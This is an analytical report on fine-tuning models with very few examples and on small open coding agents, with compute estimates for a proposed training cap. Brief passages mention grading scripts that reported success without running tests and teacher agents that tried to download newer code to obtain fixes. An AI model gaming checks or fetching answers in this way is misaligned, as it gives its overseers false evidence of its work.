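Between 2023 and 2025, four projects fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples or fewer and reported that the resulting models matched or beat others trained on far more. The first project covered ordinary conversation, the next two mathematics, and the last agents. All four used supervised fine-tuning, so training needed no rollouts and very little compute.

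### Conversation and mathematics

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers. They chose 750 from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Human judges compared the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, to 300 new prompts with those of the leading chatbots of the time. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA's training examples came to about 750,000 tokens, so 15 passes over them took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP.

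Zhou and colleagues explained this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Their experiment tested this only weakly, because judges may prefer answers for their format alone. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model tuned on LIMA's examples with one tuned on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The model tuned on mathematics problems was much better at mathematics, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers even though many of them were wrong.

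Problems with a single right answer make a better test. In early 2025, two groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter open-weight model, on worked solutions to difficult problems. Each group then tested its model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems. They dropped the problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger reasoning models solved too often. They sampled the rest for variety until 817 remained. For each problem, they collected solutions written by people and models, discarded the wrong ones, and chose those that explained the difficult steps at length and included frequent checks of the work.

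In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. They then drew 1,000 of these questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. Scher and colleagues' estimates for these chips imply that this used about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

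Muennighoff and colleagues also used a trick called budget forcing while the model was answering. When the model is about to end its reasoning early, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait". The model then continues reasoning and often corrects a mistake.

The table shows what different sets of examples did for Qwen2.5 models of this size.

| Examples used for tuning | Number | AIME 2024 score | Reported by |
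|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | Ye and colleagues |
| None | 0 | 26.7% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| NuminaMath, a random sample | 100,000 | 6.5% | Ye and colleagues |
| An early OpenThoughts dataset | 114,000 | 50.2% | Ye and colleagues |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | Ye and colleagues |
| s1's pool, 1,000 at random | 1,000 | 36.7% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| s1's chosen 1,000 | 1,000 | 50.0%, or 56.7% with budget forcing | Muennighoff and colleagues |
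| s1's whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| DeepSeek's R1 examples | 800,000 | 72.6% | Muennighoff and colleagues |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little. The two scores for the untuned model differ partly because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one.

Choosing examples carefully clearly helps. Training on the chosen 1,000 examples took seven chip-hours and worked about as well as training on the whole pool of 59,000, which took 394. In another of Ye and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on the best-written solutions to a set of 500 problems scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on the worst-written solutions to the same problems. But a model the same size as s1, trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, scored about 16 points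 above s1's best score, and Muennighoff and colleagues say it is an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever match that.

The compute for these small training runs also excludes the compute used to choose the examples. If a model with 7 billion parameters made one attempt of 1,000 tokens at each of 10 million problems in the first round of filtering, that round would take about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. A training pass over LIMO's 817 solutions takes at most 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, since Ye and colleagues limited each solution to 16,384 tokens. On these assumptions, the first round of filtering would take over 50 times as much compute as a training pass.

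### Seventy-eight records of agent work

None of these models was an agent. In September 2025, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues applied the same idea to agents in *LIMI*, a paper from the research group behind LIMO. They tuned GLM-4.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 355 billion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for each token.

Sixty of the 78 requests came from the everyday work of software developers and researchers. The other 18 were chosen from several thousand that GPT-5 created from pull requests in 100 popular GitHub projects, because they suited the two areas covered, software development and research. Four doctoral students worked through all 78 requests with GPT-5 in a command-line program, trying again until each job succeeded. The resulting trajectories, which include the students' feedback, average 42,400 tokens, and the longest has 152,000.

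Training on them takes remarkably little compute:

78 × 42,400 ≈ 3.3 million tokens

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^17 FLOP for each pass.

For a model of this active size, each trillion tokens of pre-training takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 300,000 times as much compute as one pass over the 78 trajectories. If pre-training covered 20 trillion tokens, it took about six million times as much.

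On AgencyBench, a test of long software and research jobs, the tuned model averaged 73.5%, compared with 45.1% for GLM-4.5 before tuning. Xiao and colleagues also tuned GLM-4.5 on 10,000 coding examples from another project, and that version scored 47.8%. The widely quoted 53.7% gain over that version is relative, and the absolute gap is 25.7 percentage points. Tuning on two other datasets, with 7,610 and 260 examples, lowered GLM-4.5's score to 36.7% and 29.2%. LIMI therefore beat datasets poorly suited to this test, which is a weaker result than beating a large dataset of the same kind of work.

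AgencyBench is also a favorable test for LIMI, because the same research group built it and the model worked in the same command-line program that the students had used to record the training trajectories. It has only ten tasks, each with several parts. The training requests also closely resemble the test tasks. The paper illustrates its requests with a five-part project to program the board game Gomoku, which is also one of the ten test tasks. Many of the research requests came from the group's own papers, and another test task uses a dataset from one of those papers. This doesn't prove that the model trained on test tasks, but part of the gain probably comes from learning how this group sets up and carries out its work.

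The gains on other groups' benchmarks are much smaller. Across seven scores for customer service, programming and scientific computing, the average rose from 42.1% to 45.6% when the models used the command-line program. Without the program, the average rose by about one point, and the score for retail customer service fell from 52.6% to 49.1%. Xiao and colleagues report a higher "generalization" average of 57.2%, but that average includes AgencyBench, and the scores they list under "generalization" average 54.0%.

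The same tuning doubled the AgencyBench score of GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller relative with 106 billion parameters, from 17.0% to 34.3%. That is still below the larger model's score before tuning. On the seven outside scores, the smaller model gained less than a point on average.

A few dozen trajectories can make a strong model much better at tasks like the ones they cover, but LIMI offers little evidence that they make it a better agent in general.

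### Teaching a skill or drawing it out

Muennighoff and colleagues think so few examples can change a model so much because the trillions of tokens in its pre-training data already included a great deal of reasoning, and the examples merely "activate" the ability to reason. Ye and colleagues agree, and add that this works only if the model has learned enough mathematics and has room to reason at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (March 2026), a longer work, repeats the claim but relies on the same s1 model, so it adds no independent evidence.

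The best support comes from training a weaker model on the same examples. Ye and colleagues tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same number of parameters, on LIMO's 817 solutions. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, and 60.4% on an easier set of mathematics problems, compared with 94.8%. They attribute the difference to the newer model's better pre-training data, especially in mathematics and code. Since the examples were identical, the 47-point gap on AIME came from differences between the models that existed before tuning.

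A second clue is that an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of s1's chosen solutions correct, yet training on them nearly doubled the model's score. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tried several ways of removing bad answers from a much larger dataset, and none clearly beat keeping every answer. If the examples mainly taught mathematical facts, so many errors should have done harm. The results make more sense if the model mostly learns to work at length and check itself, although a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps.

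Researchers can also test for the ability directly by measuring pass@k, the chance that the untrained model succeeds at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it within 128 attempts and a 99% chance within 1,024. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared pass@k before and after RL and found that base models already produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. This suggests that RL mostly makes successful behaviour more frequent.

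Later work found exceptions to that pattern. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models with RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, and especially in mathematics, the trained models solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts than before, consistent with the 2025 study. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task at which the base model rarely succeeded, training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% within 1,024. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in coverage on a programming benchmark. On many tasks outside mathematics, the same training moved Qwen and Gemma in opposite directions.

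Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies that the Qwen model used before and after training, sampling 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The model may have learned these strategies in training, but 16 answers are too few to be sure, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that RL can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common.

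The most serious difficulty for the theory that examples only draw out an ability is that more of them keep helping. Guha and colleagues ran over 1,000 controlled experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model less than a quarter the size of the one used for LIMO and s1. Scores kept rising as they went from 316 examples to 31,600, so they built a dataset of 1.2 million. They report that it also outperforms the small LIMO and s1 datasets on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Successive releases of their data show how far a small model can go:

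| Examples | AIME 2024 score of the 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% |
| 1 million | 60.7% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% |

Each release also improved the recipe, so better selection accounts for some of this rise. For instance, questions from the two best programming sources gave an average score about five points higher than the same number of questions from 16 sources. Even so, the last model beat the 32-billion-parameter models that Ye and colleagues had tuned on 817 examples and Muennighoff and colleagues on 1,000. That would be hard to explain if a few examples merely activated an ability the model already had. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning is less superficial than the style changes that researchers following up on LIMA had studied.

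The two explanations can both be true if they apply to different amounts of training. A thousand examples probably can't give a model much knowledge, but they can change how it uses what it has already learned. Hundreds of thousands of examples seem to add skill, at least to a small model.

For agents, however, even drawing out an ability the model already has can have large effects. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the agent must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it finishes 12% of jobs. At 99%, it finishes 82%. Training that only makes good steps more frequent would therefore make an unreliable agent useful, or dangerous, without teaching it any new steps.

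### What each answer means for a cap

Suppose first that a government caps the training of new base models and that no stronger models are in circulation. If examples only draw out abilities a model learned in pre-training, no choice of examples can take it far beyond them, and the cap does much of what its drafters want. But how much a model learns in pre-training doesn't depend on FLOP alone. Ye and colleagues say the Qwen model responded so well to their examples because it had better pre-training data, and a developer could look for similar improvements without exceeding the cap.

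If examples can also teach new skills, the cap is even weaker, since a developer could build a modest, legal base model and then add those skills through post-training. Training on even very large sets of examples takes little compute. If the 1.2 million examples from Guha and colleagues average 10,000 tokens, one pass over them with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is a twentieth of the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval, and a two-hundredth of its limit on post-training.

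The situation is different when strong open-weight models remain in circulation, as they would under that draft. If examples only draw out abilities, the owners of those models can do this immediately, because the part of the work that takes the most compute is already done. In a post written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, its probable base model. The score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also reasons for longer before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

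If examples only bring out what the released models have already learned, the models' abilities would at least level off once people had found good ways to do this. If models can learn new abilities from examples, that limit would keep rising as people gathered better data, even if nobody trained a new base model.

Under either explanation, a FLOP limit on post-training does little to restrict training on datasets this small. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 4,000 training runs like s1's, and a developer could do 400 of them before reaching the level that requires approval. s1's training run used 16 chips for less than half an hour, so a government worried about what a thousand examples can do would have to control who holds the weights of strong models.

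## Small open models trained on software-engineering tasks

LIMI's 78 trajectories improved a 355-billion-parameter model that could already do a good deal of agent work. Research on coding agents is a harder test of training data, because several groups started from models less than a quarter of that size. Some could fix almost no bugs in a real codebase before training, but the best now fix more than 60% of the bugs in the most widely used test.

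### Making a training task from a repository

Most developers build training tasks as SWE-bench did, from accepted pull requests whose tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Pan and colleagues' SWE-Gym was the first set of such tasks made for training. The slow part is getting old code to run, since each version of a project needs particular versions of Python and many other packages. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *MEnvAgent* that environments built by hand are of good quality but take a lot of labour.

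Agents can now do most of the work of turning pull requests into training tasks. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe building OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 Python tasks, for about $891,000. They ran an automatic pipeline on about 572,000 pull requests that came with a written report of the problem and changed more than test files. One agent read the project's setup instructions, another wrote the recipe for a container, and a third wrote a script to run the relevant tests, adding new tests where needed. The system then ran the script with and without the human-written fix. When something went wrong, another agent read the logs and sent the recipe or the script back for correction. It also looked for scripts that reported success without running any tests. About 8% of the pull requests became working tasks.

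Guo and colleagues' system, which applies the same before-and-after check, produced valid tasks for about 38% of 1,000 test cases in ten programming languages. It did worst with large projects and often failed to compile C and C++ code.

A task can pass this check and still be useless. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the change requested in the report is to compare a full commit identifier, but the human fix compares only the first seven characters, and the tests accept that. An agent that follows the report is therefore graded on different behaviour from what the report describes. In another example, the report includes the file name and the exact text to change, so the agent has nothing to work out.

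Developers can also create bugs instead of looking for them. SWE-smith, a 2025 project, took 128 codebases with working tests, broke the code so that some tests failed, and had a model write a report of each bug. This produced about 50,000 tasks. The method is efficient because one container can serve hundreds of tasks. The Qwen3-Coder-Next technical report (Qwen, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team extended this method to about 800,000 tasks in more than nine languages. The team kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass again.

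### Trajectories without tests

All these methods need a codebase with good tests. Shen and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, found a way to do without them. They released the resulting agent, SERA, in January 2026. Their method uses a teacher model to make up a task and then solve it:

1. The researchers pick a random function from one of 121 codebases and tell the teacher that it has a certain kind of bug, drawn from a list of 51. The prompt is deliberately vague, and the teacher often ends up tidying the code or improving its documentation. Its changes form the patch P₁.
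2. The teacher reads the record of its own work and writes a pull request describing the change.
3. The teacher starts again from the original code with only this description and tries to reproduce the change. The result is the patch P₂.
4. A program compares the two patches line by line.

The comparison gives the share of the first patch that the second one reproduces:

$$r=\frac{|P_2\cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

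If the first patch changes ten lines and the second contains six of those changes, r is 0.6. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory hard-verified if r is 1, soft-verified if it is between 0 and 1, and unverified if it is 0. An r of 1 shows only that the teacher made the same change twice. Both patches could be wrong, and r does not account for extra lines in the second one.

They used this method to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 25,224 trajectories from GLM-4.6, a teacher model with 357 billion parameters. The training raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators had checked, from 24.4% to 49.5% with a context window of 32,000 tokens. With a 64,000-token window, the trained model scored 54.2%.

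Verification made little difference. Shen and colleagues trained models on sets of up to 7,400 trajectories, filtered at different values of r, and the scores stayed within about three points of each other. Unverified trajectories from the first rollout worked about as well. Stricter filtering showed no sign of helping, though with only three runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. For the final model, they set no minimum value of r.

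Their explanation is that a student first has to learn to find its way around a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, and a trajectory can teach this even if the final patch is wrong. They warn that correct code may become essential once a model has learned these skills, but they could not test this at their scale. The teacher's written reasoning mattered far more than the correctness of its patches. When they removed the reasoning from 4,200 trajectories and left only the commands, the score fell from 41% to 23%, slightly below the untrained model's.

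*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) also supports the finding. In the first stage of data collection, the teacher could read and edit files but not run code. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues collected 300,000 of these trajectories from 150,000 tasks, without building a separate environment for each task. Training on them brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and a 14-billion-parameter model to 54.5%. They then added about 13,000 trajectories in which the teacher could run code, without checking whether it had solved the tasks. This raised both scores by about six points.

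These results weaken one part of the argument for environments. RL needs a reliable grader, but a developer who can imitate a strong teacher model can manage with a rough grader or none.

A teacher limits how well its student scores, and SERA's 49.5% is well below its teacher's 60.8%. Shen and colleagues came closest to matching a teacher by training on a single codebase. After training on 8,000 trajectories from the web framework Django, at a cost of about $1,300, the student scored 52.2% on Django's tasks and its teacher, the smaller GLM-4.5-Air, scored 51.2%. Shen and colleagues place little confidence in this difference. The student scored lower than the teacher on one of the two other codebases they tried, and on all three when both models could use 64,000 tokens.

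### What SERA cost in dollars and in FLOP

Shen and colleagues report a headline cost of $2,000, equivalent to 40 days on one Nvidia H100 graphics chip at their price of $2 an hour. This covers generating the data and training on it, but only enough to match DeepSWE, an earlier agent that scored 42.2%. At their price of about $0.17 per trajectory, the data and training for the model that scored 49.5% would cost about $4,300.

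The SERA paper claims that SERA is 26 times cheaper than RL and 57 times cheaper than earlier synthetic-data methods. The RL comparison is with SkyRL-Agent, which cost about $9,200 to train and scored 39.4%. According to the paper's fitted curve, SERA reaches that score for $352. Both agents started from Qwen3-32B, so the comparison is reasonably fair, although SkyRL-Agent had no teacher model to learn from.

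Much of SERA's 57-fold cost saving over SWE-smith comes from the choice of models. The figure compares the $3,395 that SWE-smith needed to reach 32.6% with an estimated $60 for SERA, but SWE-smith used an older base model and a more expensive teacher. SERA still did better when Shen and colleagues gave both methods the same base model, the same teacher and 4,776 trajectories each, scoring 30.0% to SWE-smith's 25.3%.

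Forty days on one chip is 960 hours. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision usual in training, and a well-run job uses perhaps 40% of that:

960 × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues assume a faster rate for these chips, which would give about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The true figure may be lower than either estimate, because part of the time went to generating data, which usually uses chips less efficiently than training. Counting tokens leads to a similar conclusion for the better model. Three passes over 25,224 trajectories of at most 32,768 tokens take at most 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, excluding the teacher model's compute.

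By the figure of 1.4 × 10^21, the whole project used a seventh of the compute at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval, and about a seventieth of the agreement's limit on post-training. If Alibaba trained the base model, Qwen3-32B, on 36 trillion tokens, as in the worked example at the start, pre-training took about 5,000 times as much compute as SERA.

RL would have been easier for inspectors to notice. DeepSWE, which was trained with RL, took 9,180 chip-hours on the same kind of chip. At the same utilization, that is about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would need approval. Learning from a teacher model reached the same score with about a tenth of the chip time.

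### More data and smaller models

Other projects have used more tasks or stronger teachers than SERA, or both. Ludwig and colleagues measured the Qwen3-Coder-Next score in the table, and the other scores come from each project's own developers.

| Project | Base model | Parameters | Training material | Method | Teacher | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA | Qwen3 | 32 billion | 25,224 trajectories made without tests | SFT | GLM-4.6 | 49.5%; 54.2% with 64,000 tokens |
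| MEnvAgent | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7, 14 and 32 billion | 3,005 tasks from pull requests | SFT | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8%, 39.8% and 54.6% |
| SWE-HERO | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7, 14 and 32 billion | 150,000 tasks without running code, then 13,000 with | SFT | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 52.7%, 60.8% and 62.2% |
| OpenSWE | Qwen2.5 | 32 and 72 billion | About 9,000 tasks selected from 45,320 | SFT | GLM-4.7 | 62.4% and 66.0% |
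| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen3-Next | 80 billion, 3 billion active | About 800,000 tasks with injected bugs, plus others from pull requests | Further pre-training, SFT and RL | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 71.3% |

The largest gain is in MEnvAgent, where Guo and colleagues raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 7.5% to 54.6% with 3,872 trajectories from only 3,005 tasks. Some of those 47 points probably came from learning the required command format. Shen and colleagues point out that a model that can't reliably issue commands in that format fails as an agent, however well it understands code. Guo and colleagues also used the same data to train two models that already had practice as agents, and the gains were much smaller. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 45.2% to 53.4% and GLM-4.5-Air from 58.0% to 62.8%.

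More data helped the smallest models most. MEnvAgent and SWE-HERO used the same three base models and the same software for running the agent, so their scores can be compared at each model size. The largest model beat the smallest by 33 points with MEnvAgent's few thousand trajectories, but by less than 10 points with SWE-HERO, which had about 80 times as many.

OpenSWE shows a similar pattern. Fu and colleagues also trained their models on tasks from SWE-rebench, the automated collection that Kourabi and Patel described. The 72-billion-parameter model led the 32-billion-parameter one by 13 points when both were trained on SWE-rebench, but by less than four when they were trained on OpenSWE. Switching to OpenSWE raised the smaller model's score by 12 points and the larger model's by fewer than three. OpenSWE is both bigger and more carefully filtered than SWE-rebench, so the result does not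 show whether quantity or quality caused the improvement.

This is good evidence that data can make up for some of a model's size, at least in fixing bugs, though size may still matter. SWE-HERO's teacher scores 69.6%, so its larger students may have had little left to learn from it while the smaller ones caught up. Shen and colleagues had less success with an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 31.7% whether it learned from GLM-4.5-Air or the stronger GLM-4.6. SkyRL's developers trained an agent of the same size with RL and no teacher, and it scored only 9.4%.

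Fu and colleagues also credit part of their success to choosing tasks of the right difficulty. GLM-4.7 attempted every task four times, and they kept successful trajectories only from tasks it had solved once or twice. This removed tasks that were too easy or impossible. The reasoning matches what RL developers say about pass rates, though Fu and colleagues measured the teacher's pass rate, not the student's. They say the filter made training much more efficient, but they publish no comparison with unfiltered tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

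Agents built from the same base model show most clearly how much post-training can add. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in 2024. Fu and colleagues list agents that other groups built from it in 2025, including one from the R2E-Gym project at 34.4% and SWE-smith's at 40.2%. In 2026, Ludwig and colleagues reached 62.2% with the same model. Because its pre-training did not change, the whole gain came from better trajectories and teachers, longer contexts and better software for running agents.

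### How much the scores mean

Small differences in score between these projects are not good evidence that one model is better than another. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with different random seeds and found that scores typically varied by about 1.2 points. They advise readers to distrust improvements below two or three points when a study has only three runs. By that standard, the best 32-billion-parameter models in the table are tied.

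More seriously, some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and published the results in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had such tests, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every problem properly might therefore score little more than 84%. The faulty tests mainly distort scores near the top, and matter less for comparing an agent at 25% with one at 50%.

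The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. The same may be true of the small models, because the tasks come from well-known public projects, with Django alone supplying 231 of the 500. Fu and colleagues and the Qwen team removed tasks that overlap with the benchmark from their training sets, but the base models' pre-training data may still contain benchmark problems. Contamination alone can't explain why the same base model scored 7.5% before further training and 54.6% after, but that training may have helped it use fixes from its pre-training data.

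A project's stored history can also leak answers. Guo and colleagues closed this loophole in their tests and say that their scores may be slightly lower as a result. Ludwig and colleagues deleted later commits before the teacher began work, while Fu and colleagues discarded trajectories in which the teacher had tried to download newer code. SERA has a subtler connection to the benchmark, because its teacher was given an example from SWE-bench Verified as a format to copy when writing pull requests. Shen and colleagues say that their data contains nothing about the benchmark's bugs, but the student was trained on descriptions written in the benchmark's style.

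SWE-bench Multilingual, a newer benchmark, has 300 tasks in languages other than Python, and the small models' scores drop more on it than the strong models' do. SWE-HERO's largest model falls from 62.2% on the older benchmark to 44.1% on this one. MEnvAgent's falls from 54.6% to 38.3%, although its training tasks covered ten languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls from 77.2% to 68.0%, and MiniMax-M2.5, a larger open-weight model, from 80.2% to 74.1%. Qwen3-Coder-Next scores 64.3%, a much smaller drop than the SWE-HERO and MEnvAgent models had, which suggests that its much broader training taught it more than how to repair Python code.

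Even the newer benchmark understates how far the small models trail the best current agents. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025. Both benchmarks consist of single repairs, while Greenblatt reported in 2026 that the best models had finished software projects that would take people months. None of the small-model projects tested anything of that length. Shen and colleagues found that SERA worked well in everyday use but sometimes tried to call a nonexistent tool because its training setup had included one. If the format of tool results differed slightly from the format used in training, SERA could get stuck rechecking the same correct edit.

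### Building these agents under a cap

The supervised projects all stay far below the draft agreement's limit on post-training. Even if all 13,000 of OpenSWE's trajectories filled the maximum length of 128,000 tokens, five passes over them with the 72-billion-parameter model would take less than 4 × 10^21 FLOP. If SWE-HERO's trajectories with running code average 32,000 tokens and the others are 40% shorter, as Ludwig and colleagues report, three passes would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for the smallest model and 3.5 × 10^21 for the largest. None of these runs would need approval, so the limit would not prevent anyone from turning a published base model into an agent of this kind.

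Governments could try to withdraw the published models, but developers could legally build new small ones. By the formula for training compute, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would let developers train a 32-billion-parameter model on only about 5 trillion tokens, but a 7-billion-parameter model on about 24 trillion. The smallest SWE-HERO model has about 7 billion parameters and scores 52.7%, while SWE-Gym's best agent, with 32 billion, scored 20.6%. Such a cap seemed to rule out useful coding agents when SWE-Gym appeared in 2024, but it would have permitted them by 2026.

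Mixture-of-experts models fit under the cap even more easily. With 3 billion active parameters, Qwen3-Coder-Next would reach 10^24 FLOP only after about 56 trillion tokens. But its training went well beyond imitating a teacher, starting with continued pre-training on trillions of tokens of code, web text and agent trajectories. This stage takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP per trillion tokens. One pass over the 600 billion tokens of repository code alone would need approval, and the whole stage would break the post-training limit if it exceeded about 5.6 trillion tokens. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to detect the further training of this model, the strongest small agent in the table, than that of any other agent there.

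A cap on training compute would have had a larger effect if it had come before the teacher models were trained. Qwen3-Coder-480B, which produced the trajectories for both SWE-HERO and Qwen3-Coder-Next, uses 35 billion parameters for each token, so its training would reach 10^24 FLOP after fewer than 5 trillion tokens. Without a teacher that strong, the developers of small models would have to rely on RL, which took DeepSWE almost ten times as many chip-hours as SERA needed to reach the same score.

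## Whether skill carries over to tasks the agent was not trained on

A developer can teach a small open model to repair bugs with a tiny fraction of the compute that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows. How much that matters for a cap depends on transfer, which is improvement on tasks the model never practised. If practice on code repairs improves only code repairs, the developer gets a useful tool, which the drafters want to permit. But if the model also gets better at running a business or breaking into a computer network, the developer has the kind of general agent that the cap was meant to prevent.

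### The comparison with GPT-3

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a separate language model for each task, such as translating or answering questions. GPT-3 learned from a huge and varied body of text and could then attempt many tasks after reading a few examples. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Mechanize, July 2025) predicts a similar change for reinforcement learning, in which developers move from a few environments to thousands of varied ones and the resulting models adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

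Mechanize estimates that an agent would need tens of thousands of years of task experience for its skill to carry over to new tasks. If a repair takes a programmer four hours, the 45,320 tasks in OpenSWE amount to about 90 working years, less than a hundredth of that. Mechanize proposes to fill the gap with replication training, in which an agent has to reproduce an existing piece of software exactly. The company concedes that writing thorough tests still takes a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom need exact copies. Replication tasks also all involve software, so success at them would be weak evidence of skill at other kinds of work.

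One Hacker News reader of *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) objected that even a very efficient way of making test suites would not guarantee that an agent could do entirely new tasks. The comparison with GPT-3 is weak here, because internet text covered almost every subject, while people who build environments favour tasks that a program can grade.

Chetan Rane, who leads product development for agents and RL environments at Scale, is more cautious than Mechanize. "There's proof that some amount of generalization happens," he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, but he added that "there are fundamental limitations". He also saw the leading companies' models becoming less alike, as some companies concentrated on coding and others on business customers. That would make sense if models improve mainly on the kinds of tasks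 they practise, although the companies may just have chosen different markets. Both Scale and Mechanize sell environments, and each would gain if its own view were right, because buyers would need thousands of environments on Mechanize's view and a new set for every kind of work on Scale's.

### Practising in one environment and working in another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested transfer by using RL to train Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five text environments, and then testing each trained model in all five. The agent shops online in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and moves through a simple grid world in BabyAI. The table shows the larger model's scores in percent.

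| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it was trained and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 in the others.

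Transfer was best between environments that required the same skill. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search bar. Xi and colleagues found that training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score by 18 points, because BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and the model came to depend on the list. An agent evidently learns its environment's conventions along with the skill, and those conventions can be wrong in other environments.

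Skill carried over much better from easy to hard tasks within one environment. When the larger model was trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them, with little forgetting in most cases. A developer could therefore assemble a broad agent by building an environment for each kind of work, although these five environments are far simpler than real jobs.

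Cheng and colleagues also tested transfer to tasks less like the training problems, using 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. After RL on mathematics problems alone, their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on eight of the benchmarks and their 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on only four. They also fine-tuned both models on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. The results were uneven, as four of the benchmarks show.

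| Benchmark | Qwen before | After RL | After SFT | Gemma before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 18.8% | 30.5% | 30.8% | 8.9% |
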